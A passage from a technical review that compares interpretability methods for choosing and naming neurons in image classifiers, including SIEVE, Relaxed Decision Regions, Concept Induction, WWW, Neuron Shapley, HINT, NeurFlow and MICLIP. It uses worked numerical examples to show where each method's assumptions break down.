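A minimum score would deal with the second problem. Oikarinen and Weng suggest one for deciding which neurons are interpretable. They asked two people to rate from 0 to 1 how well names fit each neuron's top 10 images. They then chose the lowest SoftWPMI cut-off at which the neurons above it had an average rating of at least 0.75, which was 0.16. By this rule, 77.8% of neurons in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 are interpretable. Only 0.68% of the penultimate neurons in a supervised ResNet-50 pass FALCON's threshold. The layers covered may differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the rules, since FALCON requires activations far above the rest of the layer, while CLIP-Dissect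 requires only that a word fits the top images.

CLIP-Dissect compares words with whole images, so it can confuse a concept with the objects it usually appears in. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, it named one neuron "zebra", though Oikarinen and Weng think the neuron probably detects stripes. It named another "underwater", though that neuron probably detects blue, and it did not identify a third as responding to white backgrounds.

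### SIEVE's filter and clusters

CLIP-Dissect gives every neuron exactly one name unless the user adds a cut-off. SIEVE, the method in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, first removes neurons with no clear preference and then allows the rest to have several names. Its filter computes

ratio(k) = 99th percentile of neuron k's activations / median of neuron k's activations

over the probe dataset, and keeps the neuron if the ratio exceeds 10. A neuron with a 99th percentile of 0.8 and a median of 0.05 has a ratio of 16 and passes. One with a 99th percentile of 1.6 and a median of 0.4 has a ratio of 4 and fails, despite its higher activations. FALCON applies one threshold to the whole layer, but SIEVE compares each neuron with itself, so a neuron that is weakly active overall can still pass.

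The ratio can miss a neuron that responds to only one class. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so 500 lie above the 99th percentile, but each class has only 50 images, too few to raise that percentile if the neuron's activation is flat on all the others. The ratio also stops making sense if the median is zero or negative, which can happen in vision transformers, although SIEVE normalises the activations first and this may prevent it. The exact cut-off seems to matter little, since thresholds from 4 to 12 gave similar final scores.

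For each neuron that passes, SIEVE takes the 20 images that activate it most and crops them to the region where the neuron is most active. It converts the crops into feature vectors and groups them by agglomerative clustering, which starts with every crop in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest clusters. It chooses the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which is high when crops are close to others in their own cluster and far from those in the nearest other cluster. For each cluster, SIEVE then averages the CLIP similarity between each word in the concept set and the crops, and assigns the two words with the highest averages. A later step tests these names on generated images and discards the names that fail.

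Clustering suits neurons such as number 188 in DINO's ResNet-50, because SIEVE could give it one name for mushrooms and another for water towers. But clustering can also split a neuron that has only one meaning. The silhouette score is undefined for a single cluster, so a method that relies on it alone always finds at least two. For a neuron that responds only to zebras, these might be zebras seen from the side and from the front.

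### Relaxed Decision Regions

SIEVE treats a mixed neuron as having several meanings. A concept may instead belong to a combination of neurons, as FALCON's groups suggest. Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, look for such combinations using only whether each neuron is on (activation above zero) or off.

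Their method starts from one target image:

1. Record the on/off state of every neuron in the chosen layer or layers, for the target and for the training images.
2. Count the neurons whose state differs between the target and each other image. This count is the configuration distance.
3. Take the k images with the smallest distance, including the target itself, as the positive set. The remaining images form the negative set.
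4. Keep only neurons that have the same state on every positive image.
5. For each of these neurons, compute how often it is on in the positive set and how often in the negative set. Select the t neurons with the largest absolute difference.

The Relaxed Decision Region (RDR) is the set of images for which the t selected neurons have the same states as they do for the target. Chang and colleagues found that k between 5 and 10 and t between 9 and 15 worked well in the second-to-last convolutional block. A larger t makes the region narrower and the concept more specific.

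The fifth step is an on/off version of the difference from other images, but it takes the absolute value, so it can also select neurons that are off for the positive images. Suppose one neuron is on for all the positive images and for 12% of the others, a difference of 0.88. Another is off for all the positive images but on for 70% of the others, a difference of 0.70. Both neurons could indicate the concept, but ranking by mean activation would put the second at the bottom of the list.

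Chang and colleagues' objective is a sum with a separate term for each neuron, so choosing neurons one at a time gives the best solution. For the same reason, the method ignores overlap between neurons. It could select ten neurons that all separate the same images, although one of them would be enough.

RDR doesn't name the concepts it finds, so people have to work out what the images in a region share. In one example from VGG19, an older convolutional network, the images show different dogs and other subjects, and the selected channels are active on their legs. For a more objective test, Chang and colleagues trained networks only to tell cats from dogs and checked whether the regions picked out single breeds. In ResNet-50, on average 40.8% of the images in a region were of the target's breed, compared with 32.8% for the same number of nearest neighbours by configuration distance, so selecting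 neurons grouped breeds better than the distance alone. In MobileNetV2, a smaller network, the gain was much smaller, at 34.6% against 32.9%.

Each region describes the surroundings of one image, not a whole class. A user could put all the zebra images in the positive set, but few neurons would have exactly the same state on every one, so the fourth step would need a looser condition.

### Concept Induction

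Concept Induction also compares a positive set with a negative set, but it builds them separately for each neuron and then gives the neuron a name. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) applies it to an InceptionV3 network trained on ten kinds of scene from the SUN2012 dataset. The paper studies the 64 neurons of a dense layer, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer.

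The method finds each neuron's maximum activation over the test images. Images at or above 80% of that maximum form the positive set, and those at or below 20% form the negative set. It ignores the images in between. Since the cut-offs depend on the maximum, a single image with an unusually high activation can change both sets. If one image has an activation of 10 and no other exceeds 7, the positive set contains only that image.

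SUN2012 lists the objects in each picture, and Sen Sarma and colleagues link them to a hierarchy of concepts taken from Wikipedia. A program called ECII then searches for logical expressions, such as "pillow and ceiling fan", that are true of the positive images and false of the negative ones. It scores an expression E by

coverage(E) = (positive images that satisfy E + negative images that don't) / all images in both sets

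The confirmed neurons have coverage scores from 0.89 to nearly 1, but a useless expression can also have high coverage if the negative set is much larger than the positive set. With 10 positive and 390 negative images, an expression that no image satisfies still has a coverage of 390/400, or 0.975.

The names therefore need a separate check, and Sen Sarma and colleagues used new pictures for it. They retrieved up to 100 Google images for each name and confirmed the name if at least 80% of a first batch activated the neuron. On the remaining fifth, they used a Mann–Whitney test to see whether activations tended to be higher than on images retrieved for other names. The first check confirmed 32 of the 64 neurons, and 29 of these also passed the second. These are some of the results from the second batch:

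| Neuron | Name | Images of the name that activate it | Other images that activate it | Median activation, name | Median activation, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | crosswalk | 95% | 23% | 3.20 | 0.00 |
| 19 | snowy mountain | 100% | 46% | 5.91 | 0.00 |
| 23 | fence | 100% | 79% | 3.07 | 1.61 |
| 28 | cars | 95% | 73% | 1.58 | 1.03 |

The crosswalk neuron is convincing. The fence neuron is much less convincing because nearly 80% of images of other things also activate it, so an unrelated name would almost have met the 80% requirement. The cars neuron failed the Mann–Whitney test. In all the published results, the median activation for other images is zero when fewer than half of them activate the neuron and above zero otherwise. This suggests that any activation above zero counts as activating the neuron, a far weaker condition than the 80% of maximum activation used to find the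 name.

The comparison images also make the test easy to pass. In a network trained on scenes such as kitchens and dining rooms, one confirmed neuron is named "broccoli and cheese". It is active on 95% of the images retrieved for that name and 40% of the others, but it might respond to food in general. Testing that would require comparison images of other food, much as FALCON contrasts komondors with other white dogs.

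In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) retrained the network and repeated the procedure. They confirmed 25 neurons instead of 32, a drop of more than a fifth, and 24 passed the statistical test. They nevertheless describe the differences as slight.

Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, replaced object names with measured properties such as edges and texture. They used 20-by-20-pixel patches from pictures of crops, weeds and flowers, and most patches showed little or nothing of the plant. Before naming the neurons, they reduced each layer to 50. They first dropped the quarter with the least variable activations, then kept the 100 whose activations correlated most strongly, positively or negatively, with the network's confidence,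 and finally kept the 50 most variable of those.

Of 48,013 pairings of a neuron with a visual property, 13,164 (27.4%) passed validation on held-out images. The validation rate averaged 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deepest, as one would expect if deep neurons respond to things that simple measures of texture can't describe. The rate did not follow the networks' reliance on background. Networks trained on cassava leaves could classify the patches well above chance, yet cassava had the lowest validation rate of the five datasets, at 19.2%. The number of neurons with a describable response is therefore a poor guide to how much a network depends on what those neurons respond to.

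### Does a larger activation mean more of the concept?

All of these rules except RDR rely on what Shi and colleagues call the activation-magnitude assumption. Mean activation uses it directly, CLIP-Dissect and SIEVE name neurons from the images that activate them most, and Concept Induction treats images in the top fifth of a neuron's activation range as examples of its concept.

The relationship is weaker below the highest activations. Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations for some of the best-scoring neurons. The names matched the top 0.1% well, but many images in the wider samples showed quite different things. This is partly because each class has only 50 images in the probe dataset, ImageNet's validation set. That is exactly 0.1% of the set, so even a perfect detector for one class would have images of other things in its top 1% and 5%. Colour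 names matched the wider samples better, as expected if colours are common enough to fill the top 5%.

Activation also varies between images meant to show the same objects. In their later study, Sen Sarma and colleagues paired real photographs with generated images of the same type of scene and the same listed objects. They compared the activations of neurons whose confirmed names matched objects in the photograph. Activation was higher on the real image in 65.7% of pairs when the generator worked from text alone, and in 74.0% when it started from the photograph. Some generated images may lack an object or show it badly, but the gap was larger when the generator started from the photograph, which preserves the layout. Activation seems to depend on how an image looks as well as what is in it.

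#### Neurons that respond to absence

Neurons whose activation falls when a concept appears pose a more direct challenge. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. A network can build such a neuron by combining a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept with a positive input from something else. For example, the neuron might respond to a setter's features when a spaniel's are absent.

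To find out whether trained networks do this, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 most highly activating images for each neuron in the last layer before the classifier. They pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner of each image and measured the average activation again:

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
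| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In the two convolutional networks, a random patch lowered the activation by about 10%, while a least activating patch lowered it by 68% in VGG19 and 83% in ResNet-50. All the patches were the same size, so covering part of the picture can't explain the difference. In the vision transformer, ViT-B/16, the change was in the same direction but smaller.

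Hesse and colleagues also looked at which patches suppress neurons that matter for particular classes. One neuron responds to features of border collies and is suppressed by those of Leonbergers, another dog breed. Ranking neurons by mean activation would place it high for "border collie" but miss it for "Leonberger", even though its activation helps tell the two breeds apart. RDR could select it because it is off for Leonbergers. However, in networks that set negative activations to zero, the on/off state alone can't distinguish a neuron suppressed by a Leonberger from one that is off because the picture shows something irrelevant to it, such as a car.

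The same experiment also supports the assumption. In both convolutional networks, adding a most activating patch raised the activation, from 2.98 to 3.88 in VGG19 and from 0.18 to 0.25 in ResNet-50. A method that names the border collie neuron from its top images still names it correctly, because the neuron does respond to border collies. High activation is therefore reasonable evidence that something is present, at least in these networks, but low activation is not evidence that a neuron is irrelevant to a concept. In the vision transformer, the most activating patches did not raise the activation, so the evidence for both conclusions is weaker there.

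Names based on high activations are also somewhat related to how the classifier uses the neurons. Oikarinen and Weng compared CLIP-Dissect's names for the penultimate neurons of a ResNet-50 with the names of the classes they feed. The similarity between the two names had a correlation of 0.12 with the weight between the neuron and the class over all 2 million weights, and 0.26 over the 50,000 largest. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about 7% of the variation. The match can be much closer for individual neurons. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* describes a ResNet-50 neuron that is most active on cats' eyes, and switching it off mainly reduced accuracy on cats and their relatives.

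## Choosing neurons by their effect on the class score

Switching neurons off one at a time requires an extra run of the network for every neuron on every image. Many methods therefore estimate the effect on the class score from gradients, since one backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron. WWW, named after the questions "what", "where" and "why", combines such an estimate with names for the neurons, so it can list the concepts behind a class.

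### How WWW names a neuron

Ahn, Kim and Kim (2024), in *WWW*, take the 40 probe images that activate a neuron most and compare them with every word in a concept set, such as the roughly 80,000 nouns in WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them. The score of a word m is

s(m) = average over the 40 images of [cos(image, "a photo of m") − cos(image, "a photo of")]

where cos is the cosine similarity between CLIP vectors. Ahn and colleagues call this adaptive cosine similarity. WWW keeps every word whose score exceeds 95% of the highest score for that neuron.

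The subtracted term is the same for every word, so it can't change which word ranks first, but it changes how many words pass the cut-off. Suppose three words have average similarities of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.25, and the bare phrase "a photo of" has 0.20. Without the subtraction, the cut-off is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, and two words pass. With it, the scores are 0.10, 0.09 and 0.05, the cut-off is 0.095, and only one word passes. The subtraction therefore makes the cut-off stricter for near-synonyms and loosely related words.

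WWW then repeats the procedure on 40 cropped images with a looser cut-off of 90% to find what Ahn and colleagues call minor concepts. The highest-scoring word always passes the cut-off if its score is positive, so nearly every neuron gets a name. Unlike FALCON, WWW has no rule for leaving a neuron unnamed.

### Activation times gradient

To rank neurons for a class, WWW starts from each neuron's contribution to the class score f on an image x:

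contribution(k, x) = | f(x) − f(x with h(k) set to 0) | = | h(k) · ∂f/∂h(k) |

It averages this quantity over the class's images and keeps the neurons with the highest averages. The middle expression is the true effect of ablating the neuron, and the right one is the neuron's activation times the gradient of the class score.

Ahn and colleagues write the two expressions as equal, which is correct in the penultimate layer. The class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so its gradient with respect to the activation h(k) is the class weight w(c,k), and both expressions equal |w(c,k) · h(k)|. This is the absolute value of the product that FALCON uses for single images. Penultimate activations in a ResNet are never negative, so WWW's average for a class is the absolute weight times the neuron's mean activation on that class.

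In earlier layers, the two expressions can differ widely. Suppose a class score equals max(0, h − 1), where h is the activation of an earlier neuron, and h is 3. The score is 2, and it falls to 0 when the neuron is turned off, so the true effect is 2. The gradient is 1, so the estimate is 1 × 3 = 3. The estimate is too high because it treats the slope as constant down to h = 0, although the slope is 0 when h is below 1.

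Activation times gradient can also be zero for a neuron that has a large effect. If the score is min(1, h) and h is 2, switching the neuron off lowers the score from 1 to 0. But the gradient is 0, because a small change in h leaves the score at its maximum of 1. Activation times gradient is guaranteed to equal the effect of ablation only if the score is linear in the neuron between its current activation and zero. The same problem would arise in the penultimate layer if f were the softmax probability of the class instead of its score.

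Ahn and colleagues also call this quantity a Shapley value, a term from game theory for an average over many combinations of neurons. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021), which they cite for the formula, uses "Shapley value" only for that average. It calls the effect of removing one neuron the neuron's marginal contribution and approximates it as activation times gradient.

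WWW takes its class ranking from LINe, an earlier method for detecting images unlike those a network was trained on. *Classifier-head Informed Feature Masking and Prototype-based Logit Smoothing for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) simplifies LINe by selecting the features for each class from the class weights alone. This requires no training images, but it can select a neuron that has a large weight for the class even if the neuron is almost never active on images of that class.

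WWW also ranks neurons for a single image, so that users can compare this ranking with the one for the class. On a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, neuron 30 of ResNet-50 comes first in both rankings. Neuron 1246 is third for the class and second for the photograph, while neuron 1480 is third for the photograph and isn't on the class's list. For each ranking, WWW makes a heatmap by adding up the top neurons' activation grids, weighted by their contributions. The two heatmaps for the tench are very similar, even though some of the neurons differ.

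When the class heatmap and the image heatmap disagree, the prediction is more likely to be wrong. Their similarity separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.903, compared with 0.808 for the highest softmax probability. AUROC is the chance that a random correct prediction scores higher than a random incorrect one. Low similarity is therefore a useful warning of error, but this result only weakly supports the choice of individual neurons, because different sets of neurons can produce nearly the same heatmap.

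### Four neurons and one class score

The choice of rule can change which neuron comes first even when the score is a simple weighted sum. The activations and weights in this example are invented:

| Neuron | Mean on the class | Mean on other images | Class weight | Activation difference | Contribution against zero | Contribution against other-image mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
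| B | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.80 | 0.40 |

Neuron A ranks first by mean activation, but it is highly active on everything and has almost no weight for the class. B ranks first by difference in activation. C ranks first by contribution against zero, which is the weight times the mean activation on the class, because its weight is large. The last column multiplies the weight by the activation difference, and B ranks first again with 0.99, ahead of the next-highest score of 0.90.

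#### What the absolute value hides

D has a negative weight, so its activity makes the class score 0.80 lower than it would be if D were inactive. WWW drops the minus sign and ranks D third, well ahead of A at 0.30. Suppose the class is "zebra" and D responds to plain brown coats. A reader who saw "brown coat" among the top concepts for "zebra" would naturally think that brown coats raise the zebra score.

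The missing sign also affects ablation tests of the ranking. Switching off B and C lowers the class score by 2.28, but switching off WWW's top three, B, C and D, lowers it by only 1.48 because removing D raises the score by 0.80. Switching off more neurons can therefore lower the score less, even if each neuron has a large effect.

In earlier layers, a neuron's effect can change sign from image to image. If a neuron adds 1 to the score on half of a class's images and subtracts 1 on the other half, its average contribution is 0, but its average absolute contribution is 1. The absolute average measures how strongly the neuron affects the score, but a user who wants to know whether the neuron supports the class needs the signed average.

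#### Zero or the mean

D's effect on the class score changes from −0.80 to +0.40 when the reference changes from zero to the other-image mean. D is less active on the class (1.0) than on other images (1.5), so its negative weight lowers the class score less than it would on a typical other image. Since a high value of D is evidence against the class, its relatively low value is evidence in favour. The same reasoning applies to the neuron that Hesse and colleagues found to be activated by border collies and suppressed by Leonbergers.

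The contributions measured against zero add up to 1.78, which is the average class score on the class's images, excluding the constant b(c). The contributions measured against the other-image mean add up to 2.31, which is exactly how much higher the average class score is on the class's images than on other images. The other-image mean is therefore the better reference for finding what makes the network score this class higher on its own images.

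A contribution measured against zero also depends on where the neuron's scale starts. Adding 2 to every activation of D and 1.6 to the constant b(c) would leave all the class scores unchanged, but D's contribution against zero would go from −0.80 to −2.40, while its contribution against the mean would stay at 0.40. Zero has a natural meaning in networks that set negative activations to zero, since it is the value of an inactive neuron, but it is less meaningful in a vision transformer, where activations can be negative.

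The mean has drawbacks too. It depends on the choice of other images, and the neuron may never take that value. For example, a neuron with an activation of 5 on a tenth of images and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.5. This does no harm in the penultimate layer, because the class score is linear in that layer's activations. In earlier layers, the network may respond to 0.5 in a way that is unlike its response to either 0 or 5.

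### Neuron Shapley

In the example, each neuron adds the same amount to the score whatever the other neurons do. In earlier layers, a neuron's effect can depend on which others are active. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, handle this with the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. The neurons are the players, and the winnings are any measure V of the network's performance:

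φ(i) = (1/n) · Σ over sets S without i of [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

Here n is the number of neurons, V(S) is the performance with only the neurons in S working normally, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of size |S| that exclude neuron i. The formula averages how much neuron i adds to the performance of every combination of the others, giving each set size the same total weight.

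The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the network's performance among its neurons that meets three conditions. A neuron that never changes the performance gets zero. Two neurons get equal values if swapping one for the other in any combination of neurons leaves the performance unchanged. If the performance measure V is the sum of two measures, each neuron's value is the sum of its values for the two. So if V is an average over a class's images, a neuron's value for the class is the average of its values for the individual images.

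If V is the class score in the four-neuron example, the difference V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) is the same for every S. The Shapley values therefore equal the ablation effects, and calculating them over many combinations adds nothing. They are 0.30, 1.08, 1.20 and −0.80 with zero as the reference, or the values in the last column of the table with the other-image mean.

Two neurons in an earlier layer, p and q, show how this changes. Both have an activation of 1, and the class score depends on them in one of two ways:

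| Class score | Score with both on | Ablation effect of each | Activation times gradient of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, p + q): either is enough | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| max(0, p + q − 1): both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

When either neuron alone is enough to produce the score of 1, switching one off changes nothing, because the other still produces it. Both ablation effects are therefore 0, although the score depends entirely on the two neurons. When both are needed, switching off either one removes the whole score, so the effects add up to 2. The Shapley values add up to 1 in both cases.

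The Shapley value can also fail to show that a network depends on a neuron. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of two neurons that improve performance when both are present or both absent, and harm it when only one is present. If performance is equally good with both and with neither, each neuron's Shapley value is zero, because adding it before the other neuron lowers performance by as much as adding it after the other raises it. Yet removing either neuron from the full network would harm performance, so a value of zero is weak evidence that the network doesn't need a neuron.

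*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) compares its measure, which adds up gradients along chains of neurons, with path patching, which replaces the activations along a chain and observes the output. The two methods give the same results on linear networks. On a small artificial network that approximates "exclusive or" (on when exactly one of two inputs is on), the paper's measure matches the Shapley values, but path patching from the full network doesn't. One neuron in this network is active on an input but contributes nothing to the output, so even an exact ranking by activation would be misleading there.

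#### Estimating the values by sampling

The Inception-v3 network that Ghorbani and Zou studied has 17,216 filters (convolutional neurons) before its final layer, which gives 2^17,216 possible sets. No one could evaluate them all, so they combine three shortcuts:

1. Put the neurons in a random order, switch them off one after another, and record how much the performance changes each time. A neuron's average change over many random orders approaches its Shapley value.
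2. Stop going through an order once performance falls below a minimum, and record zero for the remaining neurons, since a network that has stopped working has little performance left to lose.
3. Keep a confidence interval for each neuron's value. Continue sampling only the neurons whose interval contains the 100th highest value, because the others are already clearly in or out of the top 100.

The second and third shortcuts each reduce the work about tenfold. On a smaller network, the third reduced the number of samples for most filters from around 100,000 to under 10,000, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the ranking from the slower method.

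Ghorbani and Zou describe switching a neuron off as "zeroing out", but they hold its output at its mean over a set of validation images. This stops the neuron from passing on information about the current image while keeping the average input to the next layer normal. A filter like A has a mean near 3 on almost everything, so setting it to zero would give later layers an input they rarely receive. Any damage could then come from the unusual input rather than the loss of information. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the mean over all images is almost the same as the mean over all images outside one class.

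#### Selecting neurons for a class

For a single class, Ghorbani and Zou set V to recall, the share of the class's images that the network recognises. They first exclude the 20% of filters that contribute most to overall accuracy, then take the 100 with the highest values for the class. For "zebra", one of the top filters responds to diagonal stripes. For "dumbbell", one responds to dumbbell shapes and another to people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often include such people.

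The exclusion rules out more than 3,400 filters. A filter that is essential for zebras and many other classes can't appear on the zebra list, so the list contains filters specific to zebras but may omit some that the network relies on most to recognise zebras.

Recall counts only whether a prediction is right, so a neuron that raises the zebra score without changing any prediction gets no credit. Neuron Shapley can therefore differ from ranking by contribution even in the penultimate layer. Recall also ignores images from other classes, so a neuron that pushed every image towards "zebra" would improve recall for zebras without helping the network tell them apart from anything else.

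### HINT

A network trained on ImageNet has a score for "Husky" but none for "mammal" or "animal", so neither WWW nor Neuron Shapley can directly rank neurons for these broader concepts. *HINT* (Hierarchical Neuron Concept Explainer; Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) trains a small classifier for each concept and computes Shapley values for that classifier. It takes its concepts from WordNet, which places "Husky" under "canine" and "canine" under "mammal".

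HINT works in three steps:

1. For each image of the concept, use gradients to find the positions in a layer's activation grid that matter most for the concept. Positions that reach at least half of the maximum importance count as the concept's regions, and the rest as background.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the concept's regions from background and from the regions of other concepts. Its input is the list of all neurons' activations at one position, and its output is a confidence between 0 and 1.
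3. Estimate how much each neuron adds to the classifier's confidence in combination with random sets of other neurons.

The score of neuron d for concept e is

φ(d,e) = average over positions of | average over random sets S of [L(S ∪ {d}) − L(S)] |

where L(S) is the classifier's confidence when the neurons in S keep their activations and the others get random values. HINT retrains the classifier for each set. It then sorts the neurons by this score and keeps a fixed number, usually the top 10 or 20.

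As in WWW, the absolute value hides whether a neuron raises or lowers the score. The average also includes positions in the background and in other concepts. A neuron that detects sky could therefore score highly for "mammal" by helping the classifier rule out patches of sky, even though it never responds to a mammal.

Wang and colleagues found that some neurons contribute at several levels of the hierarchy. In VGG19, neuron 445 contributes most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also to "canine". Less intuitively, neuron 199 contributes to both "bird" and "car", and the classifier for "bird" responds to the wheels of cars as well as the bodies of birds.

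HINT's scores describe the added classifier, and the network may not use the same information. If a layer's activations separate animals from plants, HINT can find neurons for "animal" even if no later layer uses that difference. The gradients in the first step partly connect HINT to the network's own scores, but they only determine which positions the classifier learns from, not how much each neuron counts.

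Selecting a fixed number of neurons also produces a list even when the layer has no usable information. In an early layer of VGG19, the classifier for "mammal" had an F1 score of 0.04 out of 1, compared with about 0.8 in a late layer. HINT still produces a top 10 for "mammal" in early layers, but a ranking of contributions to a classifier that doesn't work has little meaning, so users should check the classifier's accuracy first.

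### Following a class back through the layers

WWW, Neuron Shapley and HINT list neurons but don't show how those neurons affect each other. Two methods from 2025, working in opposite directions, link neurons in successive layers into a circuit, a diagram of neurons and the weighted connections between them.

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) works backwards from the class score. It cuts the class's images into patches of different sizes and finds the 50 patches that most activate a target neuron, starting with the final-layer neuron for the class. It defines the target's core concept neurons as the set of up to 16 neurons in the previous layer whose removal changes these top 50 patches the most. Each core neuron then becomes a target, and the search moves back another layer.

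A layer with 2,048 neurons has about 4 × 10^39 possible sets of 16, too many to test, so Cao and colleagues score each neuron with integrated gradients. A neuron's score is its activation multiplied by the average gradient of the class score as the activation goes from zero to its current value, computed in 50 steps. They add each neuron's scores over the top patches and keep the 16 neurons with the largest absolute totals.

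Averaging the gradient solves the problem with the single gradient in WWW. In the earlier examples, it gives the correct effect of 2 for max(0, h − 1) and 1 for min(1, h), apart from small errors from using a finite number of steps. If all the neurons in a layer rise from zero together, as in the standard form of integrated gradients, it gives 0.5 each to p and q in both rows of the Shapley table. Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree, but integrated gradients take much less computation than sampling thousands of combinations.

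The score is a substitute for the definition of a core neuron, which concerns the patches a target prefers. When Cao and colleagues removed single neurons, the absolute score correlated with the change in the target's top patches at above 0.6 in every layer they tested, and close to 1 in some layers of ResNet-50. The correlation fell as they removed more neurons at once. Because the score measures the effect on the class instead of the target, it may be small for a core neuron deep in the network that matters a great deal to its target.

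For the penultimate layer, NeurFlow's rule is nearly the same as WWW's, since integrated gradients on a weighted sum again give the weight times the activation. It would rank the four neurons in the same order, C, B, D and A, if their activations on the top patches matched the class means. NeurFlow does, however, restore the sign when it draws the connections. It sorts each target's top patches into clusters of similar patches, and gives every core neuron a separate weight for each cluster:

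weight of neuron s for cluster j = score of s on cluster j / sum of the absolute scores of all core neurons on cluster j

D would therefore appear in the circuit with a negative weight. A neuron that responds to both mushrooms and water towers could have a connection for each, with different inputs.

Finally, NeurFlow groups core neurons that share a cluster of similar patches and uses the language model GPT-4o to name each group. FALCON groups neurons that are strongly active together on whole images, while NeurFlow requires only that the network has similar representations of the patches that activate them most strongly. For the class "bee" in ResNet-50, NeurFlow's groups include one for bees, one for pink petals and one for green backgrounds.

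### Following an image forward

*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) starts from an image and works towards the output. It first selects root neurons, for which the image's activation ranks in the top 1% of all images. Neuron A in the worked example would seldom qualify, because its activation is hardly higher on the class than on anything else. From each root, the method looks for connected neurons in the next layer and repeats the search from each neuron it adds until it finds no more.

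A connection has to pass two tests. In the first, Kwon and colleagues set the source neuron's activation to zero and measure how much the activation of each neuron in the next layer falls. They count any increase as zero and divide each fall by the sum of the falls to get a sensitivity score. If two neurons' activations fall by 0.6 and 0.3 and a third's rises by 0.4, their scores are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. They set the cut-off with a statistical method for extreme values, so only unusually large scores pass.

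The second test computes what share of the source neuron's highly activating images are also among the target neuron's. This share must be above the average for the layer. Kwon and colleagues added this test because a neuron can strongly affect another that responds to something unrelated, which makes the connection hard to interpret. The test favours chains in which the concept stays much the same from layer to layer, so it may reject a real connection from a wheel neuron to a neuron for whole vans if few of the wheel neuron's top images show vans.

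For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including ones for flags, a clock and the sky behind the scoreboard. It can also find circuits that several images share, such as one for wheels in photographs of tanks, minibuses and moving vans. This makes it better suited to concepts that several classes share than a search that starts from one class score.

However, the method never uses the class score, so a circuit can describe something the network detects in the image but doesn't use to classify it. The sensitivity score also removes all inhibitory connections, so the method would miss a neuron that helps a class by suppressing evidence for other classes. If either neuron p or neuron q is enough to activate a later neuron, the method would find no connection from either, because it switches off only one neuron at a time. Kwon and colleagues chose to do this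 because testing every combination would take too long.

### MICLIP

In MICLIP (Mechanism-Interpretability via Contrastive Learning), Shi and colleagues learn a linear map from a layer's activations into CLIP's space of images and text, then look for the neurons whose direction in that space is closest to a concept. They don't choose neurons by their activation or by the effect of ablating them.

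For training, they run 100,000 ImageNet images through the network and record each image's activations in the chosen layer and the label the network predicts. The map turns the activations into a vector, and training pulls this vector towards CLIP's vector for the image and CLIP's text vector for the predicted label. They use the same training method as CLIP but update only the map, leaving CLIP fixed.

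MICLIP uses the network's predicted label because it may be wrong. If the network calls a sea anemone a feather boa, the label pulls the activations towards "feather boa" and the image pulls them towards what it shows. Other naming methods use only the image, so the network's mistake doesn't affect the names they find.

Because the map is linear, the vector for a whole image is a sum over neurons:

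E(h) = h(1)·m(1) + h(2)·m(2) + … + h(K)·m(K)

Here m(k) is neuron k's vector, one column of the learned map. To find the neurons for a concept, MICLIP computes the cosine similarity between each m(k) and the concept's text vector, and keeps the five neurons with the highest similarity. After training, looking up another concept requires only one more text vector, so a user can search for "striped" even though ImageNet has no such class. WWW and Neuron Shapley would need a class score or some other measure of performance for "striped".

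Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so MICLIP's ranking doesn't depend on the size of a neuron's activation and avoids the activation-magnitude assumption. But the ranking doesn't depend on the length of m(k) either, so it measures how well a neuron's direction fits the concept and not how much the neuron contributes. A neuron with a very short vector has almost no effect on E(h), yet it ranks first if its vector points exactly towards the concept.

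The sign of a neuron's activation affects its cosine similarity, because multiplying a vector by a negative number reverses it and turns a similarity of 0.6 into −0.6. MICLIP gives every neuron a positive activation of 1 when comparing it with a concept. A neuron that supports a class through negative or unusually low activations, as D does, may therefore have a vector that points away from the class and rank near the bottom. Selecting the neurons with the highest similarities would then tend to overlook the same neurons that Shi and colleagues criticize other methods for missing.

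The MICLIP paper also describes its method as "causal-aware" because it uses the model's output. But the training data contain only activations and the corresponding predictions, without any interventions. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and later layers use one and ignore the other. The map cannot learn from these data which of the two affects the prediction, so MICLIP could rank the unused neuron first. Computing gradients or ablating each neuron would show which one the later layers use.

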